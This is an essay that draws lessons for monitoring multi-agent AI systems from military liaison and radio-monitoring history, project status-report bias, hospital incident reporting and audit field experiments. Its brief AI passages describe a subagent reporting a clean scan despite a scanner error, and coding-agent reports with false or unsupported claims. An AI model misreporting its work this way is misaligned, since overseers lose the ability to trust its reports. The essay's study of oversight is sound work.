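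The source of a Phantom message was usually a staff officer or the commander of the unit concerned, so many messages contained the unit's own account of itself. They reached the top faster than routine reports and fewer people had reworded them, but a mistake by the major would have reached the top just as fast.

A patrol sent its message in cipher to the Phantom squadron at army headquarters, which deciphered and verified it, then passed it to the operations staff. The Phantom detachment at the corps, the level between division and army, listened to the same transmission and deciphered it for the corps commander. Detachments with the other divisions of the corps did the same. One report on Phantom's work in the American sector after the Normandy landings found that information usually got through within half an hour of the event.

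Because the transmission was shared, a corps commander did not have to learn about his own troops from an angry superior. Division commanders, however, sometimes heard news of their troops after the corps commanders did. When Allied forces encircled the German troops at Falaise in August 1944, Phantom patrols made the first contact, and two corps commanders knew of it before the commanders of the leading divisions.

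A second British organization, the "J" service, listened to British units' own radio networks. The Eighth Army used it extensively in North Africa, and in 1944 the British combined its listening sections with the Phantom patrols. The US Seventh Army copied the idea in Sicily under the name signal information and monitoring, or SIAM, and the Fifth Army set up its own version for the Italian campaign. In July 1944 the War Department authorized a permanent SIAM company of about 350 people, with a headquarters platoon, one platoon for the army, two for corps and four for divisions.

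SIAM's operators monitored the command networks of units in contact with the enemy. Headquarters could use what they overheard to check other sources and to learn what was in reports before they arrived. The operators also checked whether their own side was giving away secrets over the radio. In January 1945 one company supported an army of twelve divisions. If each division had 12,000 to 14,000 soldiers, the company had two or three people for every thousand soldiers in those divisions.

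There were so few listeners for such a large force that they had to be selective. A British summary of August 1943 advised the commander to specify how much detail he wanted and noted that he could direct patrols to any part of the battle. Late in the war, the First Canadian Army gave its Phantom detachment a list of topics that included changes of plan, the state of bridges and roads, and gossip about the enemy.

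This is the closest historical parallel to reading the transcript of a layered AI system. The listeners worked from messages that officers sent one another to get something done, and listening took no time away from the units. But radio traffic corresponds to the messages between agents, not to the log of what they executed. If a battalion commander had told his regiment that he held a hill he had never reached, a SIAM operator would have passed on the same error, only sooner. Similarly, an operator listening in on the ticket run would have heard the libraries subagent report a clean scan. The developer can check that report, because the transcript also contains the scanner's error message.

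Another weakness of listening was that an outsider could not always understand the messages. Two officers who have worked together for months can settle a matter in half a sentence that means nothing to a stranger. The Fifth Army seems to have discovered this quickly. By the end of 1943 it had supplemented the intercepted messages with liaison officers, who talked to the divisions' operations and intelligence staffs. Similarly, an overseer who opens a transcript in the middle may need the orchestrator's original instruction to understand it.

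Patton could not get a SIAM company until months after the Normandy landings, so he turned a cavalry group into an information service. One of its two squadrons monitored radio traffic and sent patrols to front-line command posts, and its messages bypassed the divisions and corps. Army headquarters was consistently better informed than the corps below it, which made the patrols unpopular. Suspicion usually eased when a division's operations officer learned that the patrols could not send a message until he or another responsible member of the staff had approved it. This rule reduced friction, but it let the people under observation edit the observer's report. As far as anyone knows, an AI agent has no feelings to hurt, so an overseer has no comparable reason to let the orchestrator choose which parts of the transcript she sees.

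### Montgomery's majors

After the Battle of Passchendaele in 1917, the chief of staff of the British armies in France reportedly asked why nobody had told him about the conditions the soldiers fought in. Griffin, drawing on Bernard Montgomery's memoirs, writes that Montgomery, then a young staff officer, overheard the remark and vowed never to be so ignorant himself. When he commanded the 21st Army Group in 1944 and 1945, six to eight liaison officers, mostly majors, lived with him at his forward headquarters.

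Montgomery chose his liaison officers himself. All were combat veterans, many had been wounded, and most had no ambition to make a career in the army. The officials Downs describes shade the truth because they want promotion, but a major who planned to leave after the war had less reason to please either Montgomery or the general he was visiting. A high proportion of the liaison officers died doing the work.

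After a morning briefing, Montgomery's liaison officers drove to different parts of the front. Montgomery told one of them, the Canadian major Dick Malone, to leave out the highlights and bring exact details. He wanted to know how far forward the patrols really were, where the battalion and company headquarters stood, how much ammunition the front line had, how many casualties and prisoners there were, and what the commander had done that day and planned for the next. He also asked about the unit's spirit, but Malone could answer nearly all the other questions by looking, counting or asking for a specific fact.

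Winston Churchill once watched the officers report back to Montgomery, one after another, for nearly two hours. Montgomery questioned each of them searchingly. If there were eight, each got about a quarter of an hour. Churchill considered the result an invaluable cross-check on the reports from headquarters and commanders. Montgomery still received those reports, along with Phantom's messages and intelligence from decoded German signals, so he could look for disagreements among the accounts. He also tested what the observers told him, and one of them described the questioning as grueling at times.

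### When the observers caused the trouble

Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French armies at the start of the First World War, also relied on selected captains and majors. He attached them to subordinate headquarters, where they inspected units, delivered instructions and checked that commanders had followed orders. They reported directly to him with information that never reached him through routine channels, but many commanders lost their posts because of an adverse report. Griffin blames the excessive authority that Joffre gave some of these officers, but does not establish how many of the dismissals were mistakes.

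Even so, it was a bad way to use an observer. A captain who spends an afternoon at a headquarters may see it on its worst day, and he may not know enough to recognize a sound decision that looks odd. A commander who has seen a colleague dismissed after such a visit also has good reason to hide problems from the next captain. Phantom's rule against conclusions and Montgomery's questioning both left the judgment to the senior commander. Similarly, an overseer who finds something alarming in a transcript can check the work itself before she rejects the whole run.

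Observers without any power could also cause resentment. When a British Phantom officer arrived at an American headquarters in Normandy, the commander asked him what the hell he was doing there, "or words to that effect". Some officers compared Patton's patrols to the Gestapo. Most of this resentment faded as commanders found that the patrols also brought them information, and toward the end of the war some divisions asked for patrols before making deep attacks. A subagent will not resent being observed, but an employee might, because a manager who opens the raw transcript to check the agent also sees every request the employee typed.

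The most disputed mission of this kind took place in September 1914. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, was in Luxembourg and had little reliable news of his armies near the Marne, where a gap had opened between the First and Second Armies. On September 8 he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch by car to visit the army commanders. The next morning the Second Army's commander decided to withdraw. Hentsch then drove on to the First Army, whose staff believed it was winning, and instructed it to withdraw too. The two withdrawals ended the German advance on Paris. *Crossing the Line of Departure* (McGrath, 2006) attributes the defeat to a lack of command and control.

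Moltke had given Hentsch his instructions orally, and people later disagreed about what they were. Hentsch maintained that he had full power to order a retreat in Moltke's name. Others said he could only coordinate a retreat that had already begun. He may have stayed within his authority on either account, since the Second Army had already decided to withdraw. An army inquiry cleared him in 1917, though historians still argue about whether the retreat was necessary. The First Army's staff could not tell whether Hentsch was giving them an observer's opinion or an order from the chief of staff, and they had no document to consult.

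A developer could create the same confusion by setting up a monitoring agent to read the other agents' transcripts. If the monitor writes "this approach should stop" into a subagent's conversation, the subagent may treat it as an order, even if the developer didn't intend the monitor to give orders.

In Vietnam, senior American commanders could watch the fighting from helicopters. In the usual account, a company commander in a firefight had his battalion commander circling above him, with the brigade commander higher up and sometimes the division commander above them both. Each could radio him for an explanation while he was trying to direct his soldiers, or start giving the orders himself. From the air, the senior commanders saw where the units were but little of what was happening under the trees, so they could intervene with great confidence and a poor understanding of the fight. This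 account illustrates a danger but does not establish how often it occurred.

Commanders in the helicopters could interrupt an operation almost as easily as they could observe it. An overseer who follows an agent's run live can likewise type a correction at any moment, and theory suggests that frequent overruling may discourage initiative. The U.S. Marine Corps warns that some information is harmful because it leads to "overcontrol". It acknowledges in its doctrine that a message is more likely to be distorted with each person who relays it, but still tells commanders to reserve close personal supervision for exceptional cases. It wants them to follow events closely enough to ensure that subordinates carry out the task properly, without interfering in how they do it.

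### What the US Army now asks of liaison officers

The modern American liaison officer is more of a go-between than an inspector. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Commander and Staff Guide to Liaison Function* (2019) lists four functions for the job: monitoring, coordinating, advising and assisting. Only monitoring resembles the directed telescope. The officer watches the operations of both headquarters, tries to anticipate problems and reports on how the other commander and staff work. In the other three, the officer helps the two headquarters cooperate, for example by explaining to one what the other's troops can and cannot do.

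Two of the guide's rules apply directly to the older failures. The first is that both the officer and the receiving headquarters should understand the limits of the officer's authority, preferably in writing. That would have spared the German armies years of argument. The second is that liaison officers are no substitute for sending critical information through normal channels. If a commander learns something important only because an observer was there, somebody still has to fix the routine report, or the next problem will go unnoticed wherever there is no observer.

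The U.S. Army's manual for headquarters is FM 6-0, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*. The 2022 edition replaced older guidance on how staffs work and, according to the Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*, deals only with the command and control system, under the headings of people, processes, networks and command posts. An article on liaison duty in Lithuania from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, points to FM 6-0's list of questions that every liaison officer should be able to answer. Like the German questionnaire, such a list gives a newcomer somewhere to start and makes a missing answer easy to spot.

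### How the cases came to be chosen

An Army school developing doctrine for a new type of staff officer requested the study that became *The Directed Telescope*. Among other things, the school wanted to know how units with such observers compared in battle with units without them. Griffin had limited time and chose his cases based on the sources available at the staff college. He answered with examples, and most of the detailed ones are about famous and successful commanders.

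This makes it hard to credit the observers with the victories. He himself notes that virtually every major commander of the Napoleonic period used aides in the same way, so the generals Napoleon defeated had them too. Lee lacked a system of observers during the Seven Days' Battles, but he drove the Union army away from Richmond. Montgomery had the best system of all, but his attempt to seize the Rhine bridge at Arnhem in September 1944 failed. His majors could tell him a great deal about his own troops but much less about the Germans at Arnhem.

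Many of the witnesses also had a personal interest in how these services were judged. The U.S. Army Military History Institute's *Liaison Duties* (2011), a bibliography, describes one book on Phantom as part history and part memoir, and lists an article on the American service by an officer who took part in it. After the war, a board under Patton, who had created such a service himself, judged them an absolute necessity. Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme Allied commander, agreed that they were highly valuable but feared that careless use would damage relations between commanders. The US Army nevertheless disbanded the units soon after the war because it no longer wanted to assign scarce officers and radios to them.

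The histories are more reliable on how information traveled than on who won because of it. A historian can establish Phantom's rules for messages, the route a message took and who could read it without judging whether a general was brilliant. But a historian cannot use these cases to estimate how often routine reports failed, partly because commanders often sent observers where they already expected trouble.

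## Surveys and record comparisons in human organizations

Surveys and experiments are better evidence than military histories of how people soften bad news. Hospital studies go further by comparing staff reports with patients' charts. In one comparison, voluntary reports included 4 of 393 cases of harm.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment in which a participant learned that another person, Glen, should phone home for either good or bad news. Participants were less willing to pass on the bad news, which Rosen and Tesser called the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they designed the experiment to exclude other reasons for silence. The participant had no history with Glen, no authority over him and no responsibility for the news, and could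 expect no obvious reward or punishment for delivering it.

The effect can appear even when the messenger doesn't know the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers deliberately left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. In every city except Madrid, finders sent on more of the cards with good news than those with bad news, but only if the message was important. In a later experiment with 309 people, messengers were just as reluctant by email or text message as face to face, which fits a private fear of upsetting the recipient better than a concern about appearances.

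Charles O'Reilly studied the same reluctance between ranks, first in three laboratory experiments published with Karlene Roberts in 1974, then in a 1978 study that combined laboratory and field work. People who distrusted the recipient suppressed more information, particularly if it reflected badly on themselves. These experiments identify conditions that make people hold back information, but they can't show how often employees in a real company do so.

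### How often project managers shade their reports

Studies of software projects give a rough estimate of how often managers bias their reports. A project manager regularly tells executives whether the work is on schedule, and the executives often have no other source. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) draws on 14 studies of such reports. In one study of 56 experienced managers, the managers biased their reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. More than 40% of all the reports therefore made the project look better than the manager thought it was. The figures match those in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007).

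*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* separates a manager's honest mistakes about a project (error) from the slant he adds when he reports on it (bias), and calls the combined effect distortion. If a project deserves a red status but the manager believes it deserves yellow, he has made an error. If he then reports green, he has added bias. An executive who could read his private notes would learn that he believed the status was yellow, but she would have to inspect the software to find out that it should be red.

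The same distinction applies to an AI agent. An overseer can catch an overclaim by comparing the final report with the transcript. But if the agent ran a faulty test and honestly reported that it passed, the report and the transcript will agree, and the overseer has to check the work itself. Errors can also hide or cancel bias. Keil and colleagues conclude that pessimists file the most accurate status reports, because their pessimism offsets the problems they failed to notice.

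In 2009, Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Jeff Smith published a survey of 561 project managers that linked selective reporting directly to the executive's power, the manager's trust in the executive, and how well the executive communicated. Managers told Keil and colleagues that an executive's power over their future careers strongly affected whether they slanted reports optimistically. In another of the 14 studies, employees were less likely to report a problem if they felt responsible for it or thought there was still time to fix it.

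The 2009 survey also found that projects with better reporting tended to perform better. Iacovou, Smith and Thompson (2005), in *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, had found a similar link in two surveys, one of people who sent status reports and one of people who received them. But both groups were giving their perceptions. A manager whose project went well may remember the reports as accurate, and managers of healthy projects also have less bad news to hide. The surveys are therefore weak evidence that better reports caused better results.

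Keil and colleagues studied state government managers who reported to a technology oversight board and found several cases in which auditing made reporting worse. Project staff tried to stop auditors from learning the true status. The auditors concluded that the staff were incompetent or deceptive and looked harder, which made the staff more defensive. Several cases are too few to establish how common this spiral is. It also depends on people being able to hide things between audits, which an agent can't do once its run has finished.

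Executives may also ignore the bad news they do receive. In late March 2013, an outside consulting firm gave a clear warning about HealthCare.gov, the US government's new health insurance website, and some senior White House officials reportedly received a briefing on the warning in April. Some lawmakers reported that Congress had heard as late as September that the site was on track. It launched on October 1 and immediately ran into severe problems. Many of the auditors whom Keil and colleagues interviewed said that executives had similarly played down or ignored their findings. An overseer who has already decided to release the software won't be helped by reading the transcript of an agent's run.

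The 60% figure shouldn't serve as an estimate for AI agents. Keil and colleagues don't mention any independent check of each project's true state, and managers worry about careers and blame in a way that agents presumably don't. Yang and colleagues provide a better starting point, because they compared the claims in real coding-agent reports with records of the work. They found that more than a third of the reports contained a false or unsupported claim.

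### Speaking to the boss's boss

An executive who suspects that managers are softening bad news can talk directly to the employees below them. This skip-level contact resembles the visits of Montgomery's liaison majors, except that the majors held no power over the soldiers they visited, while an executive can affect the career of every employee they talk to.

For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) conducted 89 interviews in two manufacturing units and two research and development units of a multinational technology company. According to Psych Safety's summary of the study, they chose the units as matched pairs, with one unit in each pair scoring high and the other low on a company survey about speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

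An executive who visits the shop floor may therefore be one reason its employees keep quiet. Detert and Treviño used interviews to build a theory and offered propositions for others to test, so their study can't show how often this happens or whether the employees were right to be afraid.

*Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (2013), a later study by Detert and other colleagues, examined how a unit's performance relates to whom its employees speak to. Detert and colleagues reasoned that an employee who takes an idea to another manager may help that manager's unit or the whole organization without helping the employee's own unit. In data from credit unions, units did better when people spoke up to the unit's own leader, who could act on what they said. This is quantitative evidence about where information goes, but not about skip-level meetings.

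The evidence on skip-level meetings is thin. None of these studies compared what executives learned in such meetings with what the ordinary reports had told them, or measured whether companies that introduced the meetings did better. Leadership researchers have often neglected the difference between levels. strategy+business describes one paper as the first to examine the effects of support from immediate supervisors and senior executives together. An overseer who opens a subagent's transcript also bypasses the level in between, but she reads a record of what the subagent did, so she doesn't rely on it feeling safe enough to tell her.

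### What hospital reports miss

Hospitals allow a more direct test, because staff can report a harmful event and researchers can later look for the same event in the patient's chart. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 adults who had stayed in one of three large US hospitals in October 2004. Harm meant an unintended physical injury from medical care that required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that caused death.

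The first method was the hospital's own voluntary reporting system. The second was a computer program that screened the codes hospitals assign when patients leave. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, a structured way to review charts. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they investigate whether care harmed the patient and how badly. A doctor must then review and approve their conclusions.

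At one of the hospitals, a doctor-led team also reviewed every available record for the sampled patients, including their medical histories outside this stay. Classen and colleagues used this fuller review to estimate what share of harmed patients each method identified.

| Method | Harms found, all three hospitals | Share of harmed patients identified, one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Structured chart review | 354 | 94.9% |
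| Screening of discharge codes | 35 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 0% |

About a third of all admissions involved at least one harm. Few patients had a voluntary report, and excluding them would have left the rate almost unchanged, at about 33%. The absence of a report was therefore almost useless for identifying patients who had not been harmed.

Of the 393 harms, 227 fell into the mildest category, temporary harm that needed some intervention. But voluntary reports did no better with the worst cases, accounting for none of the 14 harms in the second most severe category and none of the 8 that involved a death. Chart review accounted for four of those deaths and the discharge codes for the other four. The counts for the three methods add up to 393, so each harm appears under only one method, and the data don't show how often the methods overlapped.

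Staff did not necessarily conceal the other 389 harms. Classen and colleagues counted harms whether or not anyone could have prevented them, and a nurse may not think of an infection after surgery as something to report. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the chart-review tool, helped fund the study, and every author had some affiliation with the institute. But a bias toward the tool would have to be very large to explain a ratio of 354 to 4.

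The discharge codes are this study's closest equivalent to a structured view, and their results depended heavily on which codes were on the list. At the hospital with the fuller review, a program with a much longer list identified 46.6% of harmed patients, compared with 5.8% for the shorter list. It also wrongly flagged about 10% of unharmed patients, up from 1.5%. An overseer who widens the rule for suspicious events in a transcript can similarly expect to miss fewer problems but raise more false alarms.

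In 2002 Elizabeth Flynn and colleagues compared incident reports and chart review with direct observation as ways to detect medication errors. They studied 2,556 doses in 36 hospitals and nursing facilities and confirmed 457 errors. Observers who watched staff give the doses detected 300 of the errors, chart reviewers detected 17, and incident reports revealed 1.

Chart review did much worse here than in the other study, where it accounted for 90% of the harms, because the reviewers were looking for different things. A serious harm usually leaves evidence that doesn't depend on anyone involved admitting to it, such as a laboratory result or an order for an antidote. A wrong dose may leave no trace, because a nurse who gives it without noticing will probably record the dose that the doctor ordered. Reading the chart carefully won't reveal that mistake, since the entry is the nurse's own account.

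In a raw transcript, an error message is like a laboratory result, while the agent's narration is closer to a nurse's note. But an overseer has a large advantage over a hospital, because the logged tool calls can still be read a week later, while somebody had to stand beside the nurse to see the dose.

Even Flynn's observers missed about a third of the confirmed errors. In a 1998 comparison by Ashish Jha and colleagues, hospital researchers used three methods to find 617 injuries from drugs. Chart review identified 65% of them, computer surveillance 45% and voluntary reporting 4%. Only 12% appeared in both the chart review and the computer results, so a hospital that relied on either method alone would have missed many injuries that the other could find. These results are a reason to give an overseer a list of failed commands and also have someone read at least some of the transcripts.

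*Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* collected 28 comparisons of this kind published between 2000 and 2009. Direct observation found the most drug-related problems and incident reports found the fewest. Manias (2013), in *Detection of medication-related problems in hospital practice*, compared seven methods and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend any one of them over another for routine use. The two reviews are compatible, since the method that finds the most problems may also take the most staff time. Classen and colleagues acknowledge that their tool still requires resources, though it takes less labor than older forms of chart review.

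### Factories that became easier to visit

Comparisons with records measure what reports miss, and surveys measure what people believe about their reports and their bosses. Neither shows that an organization gets better results if its leaders observe more, since a hospital could find ten times as many harms and do nothing about them. Giroud (2013), in *Proximity and Investment*, came closer to testing this by studying what happened to American factories when new airline routes made them easier for headquarters to reach.

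In 1985 the quickest flight from Boston to Memphis stopped in Atlanta. The next year Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and began direct flights. A company with headquarters in Boston and a factory in Memphis could now visit the factory much more easily, though it had done nothing to cause the change. Giroud found 10,533 factories whose trip to headquarters became shorter between 1977 and 2005, by an average of 1 hour and 43 minutes each way. He compared the change at each factory with the change over the same period at factories whose travel time did not fall.

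After a new route opened, investment in the factory rose by 8% to 9% and its productivity by 1.3% to 1.4%. The productivity gain added $67,000 to $93,000 to annual profit, in 1997 dollars. Routes that saved less than an hour each way had no clear effect, while those that saved more than two hours raised investment by 15%.

An airline might have added the route because Memphis was booming, and a boom could have raised investment by itself. Giroud therefore controlled for changes at other factories in the same area, many of which had headquarters elsewhere, and at the same company's other factories. He still found the effect when he looked separately at routes that came from airline mergers or new hubs, which a single factory was unlikely to have caused. The timing is also consistent with an effect of the route, since investment did not change before the route opened or in the first six months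 afterward, and productivity took at least a year to respond.

Two other results suggest that managers' time and access to information were involved. The effect on investment was twice as large at companies with few headquarters staff per factory. It was less than half as large after 1995 as before 1986, perhaps because email and video calls had replaced some trips. Giroud points out that closer monitoring could in theory have reduced factory managers' initiative, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. If it did, the benefits of easier travel outweighed that loss on average.

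But easier travel affects more than monitoring. *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms*, a later paper that uses the same airline routes, notes that shorter trips also make it easier for headquarters to give advice and share knowledge. An engineer from Boston might fix a production line in Memphis without inspecting anybody's work. The factory's manager could also fly to Boston more often to argue for a new machine, and executives may prefer to put money into places they know. Giroud's data contain travel times, not visits, so they can't show who traveled or what they did there. Researchers have to assign visits or audits at random to isolate the effect of checking.

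## Field experiments on visits, audits and being watched

When managers decide where to visit, they may pick places already in trouble, so comparing visited and unvisited places can mislead. In a trial where the places were chosen at random, visits by hospital executives slightly lowered nurses' opinion of how their wards were doing. In three other trials, checks on pollution auditors led to more honest reports, checks on village officials reduced theft, and checks on local administrators improved service.

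### Executives on the wards

In management by walking around, which began at Hewlett-Packard, senior managers visit the front line, watch the work and ask employees what gets in their way. Many American and British hospitals adopted the practice to improve patient safety. Tucker and Singer (2013) tested it in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*. They drew 92 American hospitals at random for a survey on safety, then drew 24 of them to run a program of visits and used the other 68 as controls. The second draw kept the program from going only to hospitals whose executives already liked the idea.

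The program began in January 2005 and lasted 18 months. In a typical round, four executives each spent between 30 minutes and two hours in the same work area, such as the emergency department, and each watched a different person or process. Half of the work areas also held an open meeting about safety. Afterward the executives, the area's manager and some of the staff reviewed the problems that had come up and decided what to do about them. A round took about three months, and then the executives moved to another area. The hospitals recorded 1,245 problems, including a leaking roof and a medication room too small for two nurses to use at once.

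Four of the 24 hospitals did not finish. One went out of business, another changed owners, and two had heavy turnover among their senior managers. Forty-eight of the 68 control hospitals completed the final survey. The hospitals that dropped out had answered the first survey much like the rest, so their absence is less likely to have distorted the result.

The hospitals refused to share their records of safety incidents, so Tucker and Singer surveyed nurses instead. Before and after the program, nurses rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with four statements that quality and safety were improving. The average fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the areas with visits and stayed at 3.8 in the control areas. After adjusting for starting scores, hospital size and other differences, Tucker and Singer estimated that the program had lowered scores by 0.17 points, an effect unlikely to be due to chance.

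This measure does not show whether patients were any less safe. A nurse who has just listed her ward's hazards for the chief executive may notice more of them afterward and give the ward a lower score, even if it is no more dangerous than before. Similarly, one hospital's safety officer said that the program made people more aware of problems and that they resented it if nothing changed.

The paper's abstract gives the number of hospitals as 19, but its main text describes 20 that finished, with 58 work areas. Harvard School of Public Health's *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* (2014) also gives 20. The smaller number probably comes from the main comparison, which left out two work areas that lacked hospital financial data, leaving 56. This comparison covered 19 hospitals if both areas belonged to the same hospital and were its only ones in the program.

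Results varied widely, from a fall of 2.25 points in one work area to a rise of 1.33 in another. Tucker and Singer found two conditions that went with better scores. First, in the 24 areas where staff had rated how serious each problem was and how hard it would be to fix, scores improved more when a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones that staff could fix within 30 days. A share 27 percentage points higher went with a score about a quarter of a point better. (The paper's text gives a whole point, but its regression seems to imply a gain that large only for a move from no easy problems to all easy ones.) Solving more of the most serious problems had no clear link with scores, but these areas had solved 88% of them on average, which left little variation to learn from.

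The second condition was that an executive took responsibility for getting a problem fixed. Areas where executives did this for more of the problems had better scores. More visits did not help and were associated with slightly lower scores, though that may be chance.

Tucker and Singer did not assign either condition at random. Executives may have been more willing to tackle problems in wards that already worked well, and those wards might have improved anyway. Still, the individual cases make the explanation plausible. In one emergency department, the manager had staff spend the whole safety meeting ranking the problems, which left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of them, and its score fell from 4.4 to 3.0. At another hospital, an executive watched nurses struggle in the cramped medication room. Staff and executives agreed to move it to a larger room, and the ward's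 score rose from 3.6 to 4.7.

Visits have worked elsewhere. In an experiment at a Latin American bank, branches' sales productivity rose by about 10% around the time of a manager's visit (Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran, 2019, *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around*). Idaho State University's *Study by ISU Professors Highlights Possible Pitfalls of Popular Management Practice* describes a theory that such visits lose their value when managers and employees have to take part, which might explain the difference. But researchers also influenced the bank manager's schedule, so compulsion can't be the whole explanation. The bank measured sales, which extra effort can raise within days, whereas the nurses judged whether anybody had fixed their problems.

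### Pollution readings in Gujarat

Unlike the hospital executives, who were looking for problems of any kind, engineers in the Indian state of Gujarat checked specific numbers. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to file a yearly audit with readings of their air and water pollution. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, less than it would usually cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

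Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed under the old rules. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

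Toward the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants still under the old rules, whose auditors did not know anyone might check. For airborne particles, the auditors had placed 73% of these plants in a narrow band just below the legal limit. The engineers found only 19% of them in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

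Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the fall was not simply due to the experiment attracting more honest auditors. The plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The higher fee added about 21,000 rupees ($420) to the price of each audit, excluding the engineers' visits.

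The experiment can't show how much the repeat readings achieved by themselves, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together with the new fees and assignments. The parts also depended on each other. Without the checks, an auditor could have pocketed the higher fee and continued to invent readings. Even with the checks, an auditor who depended on the factory for next year's contract would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but that evidence does not come from the random assignment.

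### Holes in the road

An experiment in Indonesia comes closer to isolating the effect of a check, because it changed the chance of an audit without changing anyone's pay. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically about $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before work began, officials in 283 villages learned that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

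Olken needed a measure of theft that didn't depend on the officials or the auditors. His engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost during construction, so his team also built four short test roads, with no theft, to find out how much loss was normal.

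About 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain of an audit. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. In one analysis, the reduction was only 4.8 percentage points for the roads alone, which could be due to chance, and 9 points when culverts and other small structures were included. On Olken's main estimate, an audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by $468.

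The threat of the audit appears to have caused the drop in theft. Auditors visited some villages during construction and again afterward. They visited the others only after the engineers had finished measuring, yet theft fell by a similar amount in both groups.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money was missing. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of it was poor procedure, such as missing receipts, which may look suspicious but doesn't prove theft. As in the inspection game, a check deters less if it often fails to establish wrongdoing. The villages' accounts also suggest that officials cheated where cheating was hardest to see. They reported prices accurately, which anyone can check. The missing money came from exaggerated quantities of materials such as gravel, which can't be checked without digging into the road.

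The audits may also have pushed some officials toward another kind of favoritism, giving relatives jobs on the road, which the auditors did not check. Relatives of village officials were about 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were about 14 points more likely. Olken acknowledges that relatives might have been better workers, but he found some evidence that the officials were doing them favors.

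He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring. In some villages, hundreds of people received invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. In others, they also received anonymous comment forms. Neither had much effect on total theft on average, but the forms seemed to reduce it by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed them out. The forms had no such effect when neighborhood heads handed them out, probably because the heads gave them to people who would speak well of the project. Comments on those forms were more favorable, even though more money was missing in those villages.

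Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalyzed the experiment and found that the villagers' monitoring did reduce missing spending, but only in villages where an audit was not guaranteed. They argue that a credible official check can discourage ordinary people from doing their own. If so, a second check may add much less than it would achieve alone.

### Phoning the farmers

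An experiment in the Indian state of Telangana tested something close to skip-level contact. In May 2018 the state began distributing about $900 million to 5.7 million farmers so they could buy seed and hire workers before the monsoon. Local agricultural officers handed out the payments as paper checks, usually at a single meeting in each village. The officers' superiors wanted to know whether the money was arriving, and they could use a call center to ask the farmers.

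Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, chose 122 of the 498 officers at random. In a video conference, the head of the state's agriculture department told these officers that callers would contact at least 100 of their farmers to ask whether and when the money had come and whether anyone had demanded a bribe. The officers and their supervisors would receive a report rating each officer's performance. A farmer had less reason for caution than an employee in a skip-level meeting, because the officer was not his boss. He could also easily say whether he had been able to collect his money.

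Muralidharan and colleagues measured the effect with bank records, which did not depend on what farmers remembered or were willing to say. In the control areas, 83% of farmers eventually cashed their payments. The announcement raised this share by 1.3 percentage points, which meant 7.8% fewer farmers went without their money. It also raised the share who cashed their payments before the monsoon by 2.4 points, from 69%. These gains are modest, but the calls cost only about $36,000, or 3.6 cents for each dollar of the extra $1 million that reached farmers as a result.

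The gap between the two groups of areas was widest on May 25, four days before the first call. The reports went out in July, when farmers had already cashed 95% of all the payments they would cash. So the officers must have responded to the prospect of the calls, since they couldn't yet have learned anything from the answers. The state attached no bonus or penalty to the ratings. The officers may still have cared about their reputation or expected consequences later, but this experiment separates the effect of checking from the effect of a change in pay much more clearly than the one in Gujarat.

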